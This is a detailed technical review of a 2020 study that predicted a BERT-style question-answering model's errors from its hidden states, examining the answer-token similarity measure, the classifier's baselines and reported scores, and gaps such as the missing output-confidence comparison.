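# Predicting a question-answering model's errors from its hidden states: the 2020 study by Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva

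## How BERT marks an answer, and what its errors looked like in 2019

A transformer language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers before it gives an answer. Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, reported that these numbers differ between a model's right and wrong answers, and that a small classifier can predict errors from the difference, by their account without labelled data. That would be useful wherever nobody has the right answer to check the model against. It would be even more useful if the internals revealed errors that the model's stated confidence misses, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues for monitoring the internals of coding agents on this basis. It is still unclear how much the internals add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large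 Language Model Responses*, added them to a detector that already used the information in the output, and its AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing) rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

### Answers that are already in the passage

In extractive question answering, a model receives a question and a passage and answers by marking a stretch of the passage. The best-known dataset for the task is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each in the text. For example, one paragraph on the weather contains the words "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Another question on the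 same paragraph asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

The true span is the text that the human annotator marked, and the predicted span is the text that the model gives. Comparing the two determines whether the model made an error, but the result is not always clear. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 of the questions by hand, and in 6.1% of them they disagreed with the crowdworker or saw more than one good answer. Some answers counted as errors on SQuAD are therefore defensible answers that differ from the annotator's.

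### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most of the early work on this subject used BERT, a transformer from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the model to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, then trained it further on SQuAD, which is called fine-tuning. A version of it marked exactly the right words for 85.1% of SQuAD's test questions, compared with 82.3% for people.

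BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. McCormick (2020), in *Question Answering with a Fine-Tuned BERT*, asked the model how many parameters its larger version has and gave it a short passage containing the answer. The question and passage together came to 70 tokens, including a few markers that separate the two. Even a one-word answer can consist of several tokens, and here "340M" was two, "340" and "m".

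Each token enters the model as a list of numbers that encodes which token it is, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. Each layer then recomputes every token's list using the lists of all the other tokens, both left and right. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token; BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state of "gravity" depends on the question as well as the neighboring words, so a different question would give the same word different numbers.

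### From hidden states to a span

To make BERT mark answers, Devlin and colleagues added very little: a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, each as long as a hidden state. Write $T_i$ for the last hidden state of token $i$. Its start score is the dot product $S \cdot T_i$ (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products), and its end score is $E \cdot T_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one over the passage:

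$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The model computes the end probabilities in the same way, using $E$. It then returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j \ge i$, that has the highest sum $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$.

Suppose that the passage consisted of four tokens only, with these invented scores:

| Token | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
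|---|---|---|---|---|
| crystals | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| within | 4 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.02 |
| a | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.05 |
| cloud | 2 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.92 |

The best span is "within a cloud", with a summed score of 8, followed by "cloud" alone, with 6. If the start and the end are treated as independent, the probability of a span is the product of its start and end probabilities. This gives 0.81 × 0.92, or about 0.75, for "within a cloud" and 0.10 for "cloud". The 0.75 is the model's output confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer. If the start score of "within" were 2 instead of 4, the two spans would tie and the output confidence would fall to 0.34.

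Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers in the QA pipeline*, a lesson in a programming course, gives real examples of these scores. It uses DistilBERT, the compressed six-layer version of BERT that the 2020 study also used. Asked which software libraries support a certain package, the model marked "Jax, PyTorch and TensorFlow" with a confidence of 0.978. The software had to split a longer text in two. In the half that contained the answer, the model marked it with a confidence of 0.971. In the other half, it marked the document's title with a confidence of 0.339.

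The obvious alternative to predicting errors from hidden states is to use the model's output confidence, which comes with every answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, let a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD decline questions on which its confidence was low. Confidence was a good guide on SQuAD, but the model was overconfident on questions from five other datasets, which included news and trivia. On an even mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, it could answer 48% while keeping 80% of its answers right. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have let it answer 75%. Kamath and colleagues then trained a small classifier on examples of the model's right and wrong answers from SQuAD and one further dataset. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Using it in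 place of raw confidence raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy, without any hidden states.

The output layer itself has nothing but hidden states to go on. Two tokens with the same last hidden state get the same scores, whatever the words are. Divide the start probability of one token by that of another, and the sum in the formula cancels:

$$\frac{P_{\text{start}}(i)}{P_{\text{start}}(k)} = e^{S \cdot (T_i - T_k)}$$

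In the example, "within" is about 7.4 times as likely as "cloud" to be the start of the answer. That ratio is $e^2$, so their hidden states must differ by 2 when measured along $S$. The model can only choose confidently if there is a gap between the chosen boundary tokens and the rest. Fine-tuning creates this gap by adjusting the whole model to raise the probabilities of the start and end that the annotators marked.

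The design alone requires this gap, but only at the last layer, for the first and last tokens of the answer, and along two directions in a 768-dimensional space. It doesn't require one for tokens in the middle of an answer, such as the "a" in "within a cloud". The gap must also appear around whichever span the model selects, even if that span is wrong.

### What the layers looked like

In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and two colleagues in Berlin examined, among other things, whether a model's layers could explain why it had failed on a question. They fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Their questions came from three very different datasets: SQuAD; HotpotQA, whose 112,000 questions require combining facts from several places; and bAbI, a set of toy tasks with a vocabulary of about 230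 words. BERT scored 87.9 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI. On HotpotQA it scored 56.8 with distracting sentences in the passage and 80.4 without them.

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva drew random questions from each test set, some that the model had answered correctly and some that it had not, and collected the hidden state of every token at every layer. Each hidden state has 768 dimensions, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to plot each token in two dimensions. They had tried two other projection methods but chose this one because it gave the most distinct clusters. As a check, they ran a clustering algorithm on the full vectors and got matching groups, though they had set the number of clusters based on the plots.

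Van Aken and colleagues use one SQuAD question as their running example: "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The answer is "detention". In BERT's early layers, tokens group by general meaning, with school words in one place and country words in another. Towards the middle, the groups reflect the passage, with "detention", "schools" and the names of the countries that practise it close together. In higher layers, the question's tokens move to the same region as the tokens of the sentence that contains the answer, which van Aken and colleagues call the supporting fact. In the last layers, most of these groups dissolve, and "detention" is separated from the other tokens.

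Van Aken and colleagues saw the same four phases on all three datasets. The last phase was expected, because the output layer requires it. The first three do not follow from the design, but the plots were not the only evidence for them. Van Aken and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, for five properties such as the type of a named entity or whether a sentence is a supporting fact. On SQuAD and bAbI, the probe for supporting facts improved from layer to layer, consistent with the plots. They did not train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones.

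Separating the answer from the other tokens seems to be a feature of span selection more than of answering correctly. GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI, better than BERT, but on a question about what frightens Emily, who is a wolf, its last layer did not separate the answer, "cats", from the rest of its sentence. It did set apart the question and the relevant sentence, along with a similar but irrelevant sentence about sheep. For some of the bAbI models, van Aken and colleagues used an output layer that classifies the whole text instead of marking a span, which doesn't require a separate answer token.

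Studies also disagree about the order of the phases. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) traced BERT's predictions to the contributions of individual layers. They placed the interaction between question and passage in the initial layers, whereas van Aken and colleagues had placed it in the third quarter of the network. They also found that on "how many" questions the later layers focus on other numbers in the passage, yet BERT still answers correctly. The presence of rival candidates in the upper layers therefore does not by itself indicate an error.

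### Confident errors and unconfident ones

The wrong answers fell into two groups. In one, BERT was reasonably confident in a wrong candidate, and the plots went through the same phases as for a correct answer but centred on the wrong span. In the published example, from SQuAD, the model answered "lectures". The question's tokens had moved next to a sentence containing that word, while the sentence with the true answer stayed among the other tokens. The error arose when the model matched the question to a sentence, and by the last layer nothing in the plot looked irregular.

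*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses a method that learns which input words can be removed without changing a model's prediction. When BERT-large answered a SQuAD question wrongly, the method still kept the words of the correct span about 60% of the time. So in many of its errors, the correct span influenced the model's decision even though the model chose a different span.

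The phases did not appear when the model's confidence was low, as it often was when the predicted span lay far from the true one. The layers still changed the hidden states, but most tokens stayed in one cloud, and sometimes the topical grouping of the early layers persisted to the end. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020) turned the plots into an interactive tool in a follow-up, *VisBERT*, and wrote that users can estimate the model's confidence from them: "The lower the confidence, the more blurry and indistinct the clusters become."

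All of this evidence is visual. Van Aken and colleagues drew their questions at random but printed only examples that they considered representative, and the one for low confidence is in a supplement. They did not count how many errors looked like "lectures", how many looked like a cloud, or how many correct answers also looked like a cloud. They write in their summary that errors can be recognised in the hidden states of even early layers. For confident errors, only a reader who already knows the answer can do this. The plots mark the true supporting fact in its own colour, and without that colour the plot for "lectures" would look like that of a correct answer. The interactive tool finds the supporting fact by searching for the correct answer, which the user has to type in.

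In these examples, the geometry tracks the model's confidence. Plots are blurred when confidence is low, and low-confidence answers are more often wrong, so the plots do carry information about errors. But the softmax output already measures confidence, and the errors it misses, the confident ones, have plots that look normal. A measurement on hidden states could still do better than the plots, since a two-dimensional plot discards most of the 768 dimensions, but it would need to be tested against output confidence.

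Muttenthaler and colleagues name the Berlin analysis as an inspiration and began in the same way. The thesis behind their study, *Subjective Question Answering* (2020), plots the tokens of single, randomly chosen questions that the model got right or wrong. The study repeats the finding for SQuAD, then replaces the plots with a numerical measure of how closely the answer's tokens resemble one another. Van Aken and colleagues had instead looked at how far the answer stands from the rest of the passage.

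## The 2020 measurement: how alike an answer's tokens are

Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of DistilBERT on SQuAD 2.0 and another on SubjQA, a dataset of questions about customer reviews. They measured how similar the hidden states of an answer's tokens were to each other, and compared questions the model had answered correctly with questions it had not. They excluded one-token answers because these have no second token to compare. This excluded the questions in SQuAD 2.0 that the passage doesn't answer, since the correct response to those is a single special marker token.

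### Questions about reviews

SubjQA's text is very different from Wikipedia's. Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues (2020), in *SUBJQA*, collected reviews of books, films, electronics, groceries, restaurants and hotels. Software extracted opinions from the reviews and identified which ones tended to occur together. Annotators turned some of the opinions into questions, and crowdworkers highlighted the shortest answer in a review or marked the question as unanswerable. For example, the answer to "Does the restaurant have a romantic vibe?" is "perfect for a date night". This question and answer share no content words, whereas a SQuAD question often repeats words from the sentence that answers it.

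SubjQA is harder for BERT than SQuAD. The model's average F1 score (here, the overlap in words between predicted and true spans) was 74.1% on SubjQA and 92.9% on SQuAD. SubjQA is also noisier. Bjerva and colleagues checked 100 of its answers by hand and classed 11% as noisy or incorrect. Its answers are typically six or seven tokens long, compared with two or three in SQuAD. A seven-token answer has 21 pairs of tokens to average over, while a two-token answer has only one, so the similarity score for a single SQuAD answer is likely to be less stable.

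### From hidden states to one score

The measure reduces the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer to a single number. Muttenthaler and colleagues first removed the padding, the blank tokens that software appends to short texts to make all inputs the same length. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the remaining tokens of each question and its passage. This time they used PCA to remove noise rather than to draw plots, so they kept enough directions to preserve 95% of the variance. In *Subjective Question Answering*, Muttenthaler writes that he also tried 90% but found the results "less insightful". He gives no figures for that setting, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern depends on the threshold.

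The last step compares the answer's tokens with one another. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an answer of $n$ tokens with reduced hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the answer-token similarity is the average over all pairs:

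$$s = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos(h_j, h_k)$$

A three-token answer has three pairs. If their cosines are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. With $n = 1$ the formula divides by zero, so one-token answers have no score.

This measure of how close the answer's tokens are to each other also depends on the rest of the text, because of the PCA step. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of all the vectors, here the token vectors of the question and passage. Each cosine is therefore the cosine of an angle measured from that average.

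Suppose a text has six tokens with two numbers each, two of the tokens form the answer, and the average of all six is (10, 10). The table shows three invented cases. In each, the other four tokens can be chosen so that PCA has to keep both dimensions, and then the only change that matters is subtracting the average.

| Position of the answer's tokens | Original vectors | Cosine before | After subtracting the average | Cosine after |
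|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart from the text, same side | (13, 11), (13, 9) | 0.995 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| In the middle of the text | (10, 11), (10, 9) | 0.995 | (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 |
| Apart from the text, opposite sides | (13, 10), (7, 10) | 0.954 | (3, 0), (−3, 0) | −1 |

The answer's tokens are the same distance apart in the top two rows, and their original cosines are equal to three decimals. After the subtraction, one pair scores 0.8 and the other −1. A high score requires the tokens to differ from the average of the text in roughly the same direction. The measure is therefore closer than its formula suggests to van Aken and colleagues' observation that the answer separates from the passage.

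However, the score doesn't measure how far the answer's tokens are from the average token. Cosine ignores length, so (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1) would also score 0.8. A high score isn't necessarily specific to answers either, since the tokens of any phrase might differ from the average token in a common direction if they share a topic. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report a comparison with other phrases of the same length from the same passage, which would have shown how much of the score is due to the phrase being the answer.

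### Where the difference appears

Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the score at each of DistilBERT's six layers and subtracted the average for wrong predictions from the average for correct ones. These are the differences on the test sets, which hold 843 questions from SQuAD and 1,145 from SubjQA:

| Layer | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.031 | −0.034 |
| 2 | +0.021 | −0.031 |
| 3 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
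| 4 | +0.023 | +0.109 |
| 5 | +0.094 | +0.133 |
| 6 | +0.095 | +0.129 |

The upper layers show a clear difference on both datasets, in layers 5 and 6 for SQuAD and layers 4 to 6 for SubjQA. These five differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since their p-values are at most 0.0001 after correction for testing six layers. The size of the effect on SQuAD is less certain. The differences at layers 5 and 6 were 0.151 and 0.157 on the development set but about 40% smaller on the test set, which contains different questions.

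Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that a prediction starts to go wrong at layer 4. The results on the SQuAD test set do not support this, because the difference at layer 4 is small and not significant (p = 0.42). Even on SubjQA, the table shows only where the two groups start to differ on this measure. The error could have arisen earlier in a form that does not affect the cosines.

On SubjQA, correct cases score significantly lower than wrong ones at layers 1 and 2. In his thesis, Muttenthaler suggests that the layer 1 result may be an artifact, because that layer mostly reflects basic properties of words. But if so, the answers in the two groups probably differ in wording or length before the model has done much with the question. Such a difference can't directly explain the one at later layers, which has the opposite sign, but it would mean that the groups differ in more than whether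 the model succeeded. The published tests compare raw averages without adjusting for length. Length could account for some of the effect, because long answers contain more connecting words and more pairs of distant tokens, and may also be harder to mark exactly.

### How much a high score tells you

*Subjective Question Answering* plots the full distributions behind the average difference of 0.13, and the scores for correct and wrong predictions overlap a good deal. For correct predictions on SubjQA, most scores lie below 0.1 at layer 1 and between 0.4 and 0.7 by layers 5 and 6. Scores for wrong predictions change little between layers and stay widely spread. At layer 5, the score exceeds 0.5 for about 64% of correct predictions and 29% of wrong ones.

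Muttenthaler infers that if the answer's tokens lie close together, the model "most probably" predicted the right span. Whether that follows depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose that it answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. Then 32 of the 50 correct answers score above 0.5, along with 14.5 of the 50 wrong ones, so about 69% of the high-scoring answers are correct. In general, a high score multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.64 / 0.29, or about 2.2. If the two percentages stayed the same, the result would vary with the model's accuracy as follows:

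| Share of all answers that are correct | Correct among high scores | Wrong among low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 82% |
| 50% | 69% | 66% |
| 80% | 90% | 33% |

If a model is right 30% of the time, an answer with a high score is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a model is right 80% of the time, an answer with a high score has a 90% chance of being right, but most of that comes from the model's overall accuracy. Flagging the second model's low-scoring answers would catch 71% of its errors, but it would mean flagging 43% of all its answers, and two thirds of those flagged would be correct.

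The score at a single layer is moderately informative. Used as a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff of 0.5, it would have an AUROC of about 0.68, counting ties as half. The exact score would probably do somewhat better, and a classifier can combine several layers, as the 2020 error predictor does.

Muttenthaler gives two caveats about these results in *Subjective Question Answering*. Some wrong predictions have high scores, and he leaves the reason to future studies. He also notes that the result is a correlation. The model might answer correctly because it has grouped the answer's tokens, or easy questions might produce both the grouping and the correct answer. He proposes training a model with an extra term that pulls the tokens of the right answer together in the upper layers. If this improved the model's answers, it would be some evidence that the grouping helps.

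### The true span or the predicted span?

When a prediction is wrong, it is still unclear whether the score describes the correct answer or the one the model gave.

The descriptions of the measurement suggest that it compared tokens in the true answer span, rather than in the span the model predicted. In the caption to their plot of the SQuAD scores, Muttenthaler and colleagues refer to similarities among tokens "w.r.t. the true answer span". The abstract of *Subjective Question Answering* uses the same term. Both texts also limit the analysis to questions whose correct answer has more than one token, which is the natural restriction for the true span. For the predicted span, the length of the model's own answer would matter instead.

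One of their worked examples fits this reading. The question, from SQuAD, is "What term did Eisenhower use to describe the character of communism?" They give the answer as "atheistic", record that the model answered incorrectly, and print six similarity scores, one per layer. "Atheistic" is almost certainly the true answer, not the model's wrong one, because Eisenhower describes the hostile ideology facing the country as "atheistic in character" in the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. The scores are therefore probably for the true answer's tokens. They rise from 0.07 at layer 1 to 0.31 at layer 5 and then fall to 0.20. For "great bathroom", an answer from SubjQA that the model got right, the score jumps from 0.29 at layer 3 to 0.62 at layer 4 and is still 0.55 at layer 6.

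The example is not proof. The six numbers could belong to a wrong answer that the table omits, or the annotators could have marked a different phrase and counted Eisenhower's word as an error. It is also unclear whether the error predictor uses the same span as the measurement. Muttenthaler and colleagues specify the predicted span when they define the simpler features used for comparison. For the similarity features, they refer only to the answer, in the same notation as in the measurement. Their stated purpose, judging answers when nobody has marked the right one, would require the predicted span. The code could show which span they used, but the paper doesn't link to any, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, lists only SubjQA as data in its entry for the paper.

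If the scores do describe the true span, a model that missed the answer had usually not separated it from the rest of the passage. This is much less surprising than a model representing its own wrong answer differently from a right one. Fine-tuning teaches the model to separate the tokens it will select, so an answer it fails to select should often remain among the others. The result still shows roughly where in the network the right answer begins to stand out. The model's design requires a gap only at the last layer and only for the boundary tokens, but on SubjQA the difference appears two layers earlier, in an average over the whole answer.

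Annotation errors would also help to produce the pattern. If a crowdworker highlighted an irrelevant phrase in a review and the model marked a sensible one, the comparison would count the model as wrong even though it had made no real mistake. The highlighted phrase may well score low because it doesn't answer the question. Bjerva and colleagues found that 11% of the answers in their sample were noisy or incorrect, and at least some of these could have this effect.

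The score for the predicted span might also separate right from wrong answers. In their introduction, Muttenthaler and colleagues write that when the model errs, the vectors of both the true and the predicted span lie among those of the rest of the passage. If this is generally true, a low score on the model's own answer would be a usable warning. But their evidence is plots, and van Aken and colleagues' plot of the confident error "lectures" looked like that of a correct answer. Settling this would require both scores for every wrong prediction, and the published table gives only one difference per layer.

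For a new question, only the predicted span is available. A score based on the true span would require the right answer, and comparing that answer with the model's would already reveal any error.

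## The 2020 error predictor: its training labels, baselines and scores

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict errors, using examples of DistilBERT's right and wrong answers. The network's main input was answer-token similarity at each of DistilBERT's six layers, and it output the probability that the answer was correct. Adding the similarities to simple features such as answer length improved the predictions a lot on SubjQA but made almost no difference on SQuAD.

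### What the classifier receives

The basic version takes 12 numbers, two for each layer: the answer-token similarity and the standard deviation of the cosines across token pairs. A two-token answer has just one pair, so the standard deviation shows only that the answer is short.

Write $x$ for the inputs. The network computes an intermediate list of numbers $z$, then a single output $y$:

$$z = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad y = \sigma(w_2 \cdot z + b_2)$$

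The weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from training, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Neural networks normally apply a nonlinear function to $z$ before the next step. The printed equations have none, so the two steps collapse into one:

$$y = \sigma(a \cdot x + c), \qquad a = W_1^{\top} w_2, \quad c = w_2 \cdot b_1 + b_2$$

This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, though the code may contain a nonlinear step that the paper omits. Without one, the classifier can learn that a higher score at some layer raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer, but not that the chance is highest when the score is in the middle.

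A second set of features, which describe how typical a score is of past answers, could partly make up for this. Suppose a new answer scores 0.6 at layer 5, and 30% of past correct answers and 15% of past wrong answers scored within 0.1 of that. The typicality of the score is then 0.30 among correct answers and 0.15 among wrong ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues blended the two figures because the new answer's group is not yet known. Each figure's weight is one minus the distance between the new score and that group's average, and the blend is half the weighted sum. The printed formula omits the absolute value required for a distance, but the description implies it. If the averages are 0.50 for correct answers and 0.38 for wrong ones, the weights are 0.90 and 0.78, and the blend is about 0.19.

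These weights do little to separate the groups, because they cannot differ by more than the gap between the two averages. In the training data, the largest gap at any layer was 0.157 on SQuAD and 0.116 on SubjQA. The blend is therefore close to a plain average of the two typicalities. Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied the similarity features by the blend or appended the blend to them.

### "Unsupervised"

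Each training example needed a correctness label, which required someone to mark the true answer span. The 700 examples for SQuAD and 475 for SubjQA came from the datasets' development sets, because DistilBERT had already seen the training sets. The typicality features also need the labels, since they rely on sorting past answers into right and wrong.

The classifier is supervised, so Muttenthaler and colleagues are wrong, in the usual sense of the words, when they write in their abstract that the method "does not require any labelled data". Their introduction has the narrower phrase "without any labelled test data", and Muttenthaler's thesis, *Subjective Question Answering*, limits the claim to "inference time", when the trained system is in use.

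The narrower claim is reasonable, because the classifier needs only a few hundred labels for training and can then score new answers without further annotation. But this requires a predicted span of at least two tokens and a classifier that works on predicted spans, while the measurement probably used true ones. The experiments also left out unanswerable questions, which a user can't filter out in advance. The classifier's 1,145 test cases would be only 28% of the 4,075 questions in the thesis's SubjQA test set.

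Like any trained classifier, the method needs no labels at inference time. A stronger result would have been a classifier that works in a new domain without new labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues motivate their work with the cost of annotating new domains, but they don't report training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on the other.

### The scores

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva compared the similarity features with three baselines. One always predicts the more common class. Another gives the network the average last-layer hidden states of the question and of the predicted answer, 1,536 numbers in all. The third uses nine heuristic features. Eight come from the text: the length of the predicted answer and seven measures of the words and phrases it shares with the question. The ninth comes from inside the model and is the cosine similarity between the average hidden states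 of the answer and the question.

The results are in macro F1. For one class, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the members of the class that the classifier identified, $FP$ the cases it wrongly put in the class, and $FN$ the members it missed. Macro F1 averages the scores for right and wrong answers, so a classifier can't do well by ignoring the rarer class. Each figure below is a percentage, averaged over five training runs:

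| Input to the classifier | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the common class) | 45.65 | 42.11 |
| Hidden states of question and answer | 63.62 | 46.44 |
| Heuristics | 87.23 | 61.90 |
| Similarity | 49.19 | 69.36 |
| Similarity multiplied by typicality | 63.63 | 58.44 |
| Similarity with typicality appended | 55.28 | 68.14 |
| Heuristics and similarity | 87.90 | 74.56 |
| Heuristics and similarity multiplied by typicality | 88.43 | 72.29 |
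| Heuristics and similarity with typicality appended | 88.33 | 76.42 |
| "CDF-aware", multiplied | 78.58 | 83.38 |
| "CDF-aware", appended | 69.14 | 90.46 |

On SQuAD, the similarity features alone predict errors poorly. The basic version scores 3.5 points above always predicting the same class, and the best version scores 24 points below the heuristics. Adding similarity to the heuristics gains at most 1.2 points, or roughly six more correct judgments among 843. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, so this gain could be noise.

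The SubjQA results are much better. Similarity alone beats the heuristics by 7.5 points, and all three combinations beat them by at least 10. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden states contain useful information that length and word overlap don't capture. But if the similarities came from the true span, part of the gain would disappear in practice, where the true span isn't known. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the six kinds of review, although the abstract claims an improvement "across 2 datasets and 7 domains".

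Some of the heuristics' success on SQuAD may come from how the test cases were chosen. Similarity is undefined for one-token answers, so the classifier's test set probably contains only questions whose true answer is longer. A one-token prediction can't exactly match a longer answer, so the classifier could learn that very short predictions are wrong. That rule would fail on ordinary questions, where one-token answers are often right.

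The baseline that uses full hidden states was also at a disadvantage because, even as a plain logistic regression, it has 1,537 parameters to fit from at most 700 examples. So its low scores are only weak evidence that those hidden states lack information about errors.

### How much better than guessing?

The first row of the table reveals how uneven the classes are. Let $p$ be the share of the more common class. A classifier that always predicts this class finds all its members, and a share $p$ of its predictions are right, so its F1 for that class is $2p/(1+p)$. Its F1 for the other class is zero. The average is

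$$m = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m}{1-m}$$

On SQuAD, where $m = 0.4565$, $p$ is about 84%, or 708 of the 843 test answers. On SubjQA, where $m = 0.4211$, $p$ is about 73%, or 833 of 1,145.

In the abstract, Muttenthaler and colleagues report accuracies of 91.37% on SQuAD and 80.7% on SubjQA. A baseline that always predicts the most common class would score 84% and 73%. The classifier reduces the share of misjudged answers from 16% to 9% on SQuAD and from 27% to 19% on SubjQA. This is an improvement, but about half of the baseline's misjudgments remain on SQuAD and about 70% on SubjQA.

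The more common class is almost certainly right answers on SQuAD, but it could be wrong answers on SubjQA. The basic model in *Subjective Question Answering* gave the exact answer to 76% of SubjQA's questions. That figure includes the unanswerable questions, which make up more than half of the dataset, so the model may have been wrong on most of the answerable ones.

The headline accuracies appear only in the abstract and introduction, so it is also unclear which version of the classifier achieved them. On SQuAD, it can't have been the version with the best macro F1. An accuracy of 91.37% means about 73 misjudged answers out of 843. With that many mistakes, macro F1 is highest if the classifier finds all 135 members of the rarer class and all 73 mistakes are false alarms. F1 is then 0.79 for the rarer class and 0.95 for the common one, so macro F1 can be at most about 86.7%. The best combination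 scored 88.43% and the heuristics alone 87.23%, both above this limit. Averaging over five runs could only explain the gap if the runs differed very widely. At least one of the published figures must come from a different test set, run or calculation.

### The score of 90.46

The version with the highest SubjQA score is unusable in practice because it requires knowing beforehand whether each answer is correct. Muttenthaler and colleagues call it "CDF-aware", after the cumulative distribution functions from which they compute typicality. It uses the typicality figure for the group the answer actually belongs to, instead of blending the figures for both groups. In the earlier example, an answer with a similarity score of 0.6 would get a typicality of 0.30 if it was correct and 0.15 if it was wrong, so two answers with the same score would get different inputs only because their correctness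 labels differed.

The result of 90.46 doesn't show what the method could achieve, although Muttenthaler and colleagues present it as a ceiling and suggest that better approximations might predict mistakes "almost faultlessly". Any usable approximation has to be computed from the similarity scores and the training data, so it would return the same number for the two answers above. A better formula could help a simple classifier make fuller use of the scores, but it can't add information about the new answer that the scores lack. On SQuAD, the classifier scored 78.58, below the heuristics, even with access to the label through these features.

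### The missing baseline

The most serious gap in the comparison is that none of the baselines uses DistilBERT's output confidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues dismiss confidence scores as "heavily dataset-dependent" and unlikely to generalise, but they don't test them.

Kamath and colleagues had published such a test five months earlier, but the 2020 study doesn't cite it. Their results partly support the complaint. When BERT-base gave an answer a probability of about 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. A single probability cutoff therefore works badly on questions from a mixture of sources.

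Raw confidence can still rank answers well when all the questions come from one source. Kamath and colleagues varied the mix of SQuAD and other questions, and found that their trained classifier had almost no advantage over raw confidence when all the questions were from SQuAD or all were from another dataset. Muttenthaler and colleagues used one dataset at a time, so raw confidence would have been a strong baseline.

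Confidence also mattered far more than length in those experiments. Removing answer length from their classifier's inputs barely changed the share of questions it could answer at 80% accuracy, from 56.1% to 55.7%. Without passage length the share was 51.7%, and without the model's probabilities it was 24.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the macro F1 scores, and Kamath and colleagues didn't use word overlap, but the results suggest that confidence could have improved the 2020 heuristics.

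Like the 2020 predictor, this classifier learned from correctness labels. It used 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 from another dataset, plus 800 for tuning. Kamath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no such labels. They ran the model 30 times on each question, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and averaged its confidence in the answer. With this method, the model could answer 57.5% of the questions at the same accuracy, slightly more than with the trained classifier, but it took 30 times as much computation.

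*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the 2020 study's result on confidence as evidence that raw confidence can be unreliable when the data change. It concludes from this and related work that confidence signals need empirical testing. Signals from hidden states need it too, and the 2020 study tested its own signal on only two datasets.

### Proposed uses and later work

Muttenthaler suggests in *Subjective Question Answering* that a system could skip answers the classifier predicts are wrong. He and his colleagues also propose using the classifier to build new question-answering datasets. A model would answer the questions, and the answers classified as correct would serve as the true spans, which would save annotators much of the work.

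The second use depends mainly on the share of accepted answers that are right, which the paper doesn't report. The remaining mistakes would be the model's most convincing errors, and a new model trained on the dataset would learn them as correct answers. The rejected questions would tend to be the hard ones, so the dataset might become easier as well as noisier.

The thesis announces follow-up work on training a model to bring the tokens of the right answer closer together. Lukas Muttenthaler's author page in the ACL Anthology lists only the 2020 paper, but the archive covers only language processing, so he may have published elsewhere. No replication or citing study has been found.

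The closest later experiment is by Goloviznina and Kotelnikov (2024), in *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*. They gave three language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, 200 questions about Russian texts, with five true and five false answers to each. They represented each answer by the hidden state of its last token and compared answers with one another, whereas the 2020 study compared tokens within a single answer. For LLaMA-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 between true answers, 0.78 between false answers and 0.73 between a true answer and a false one. The other two models showed the same pattern.

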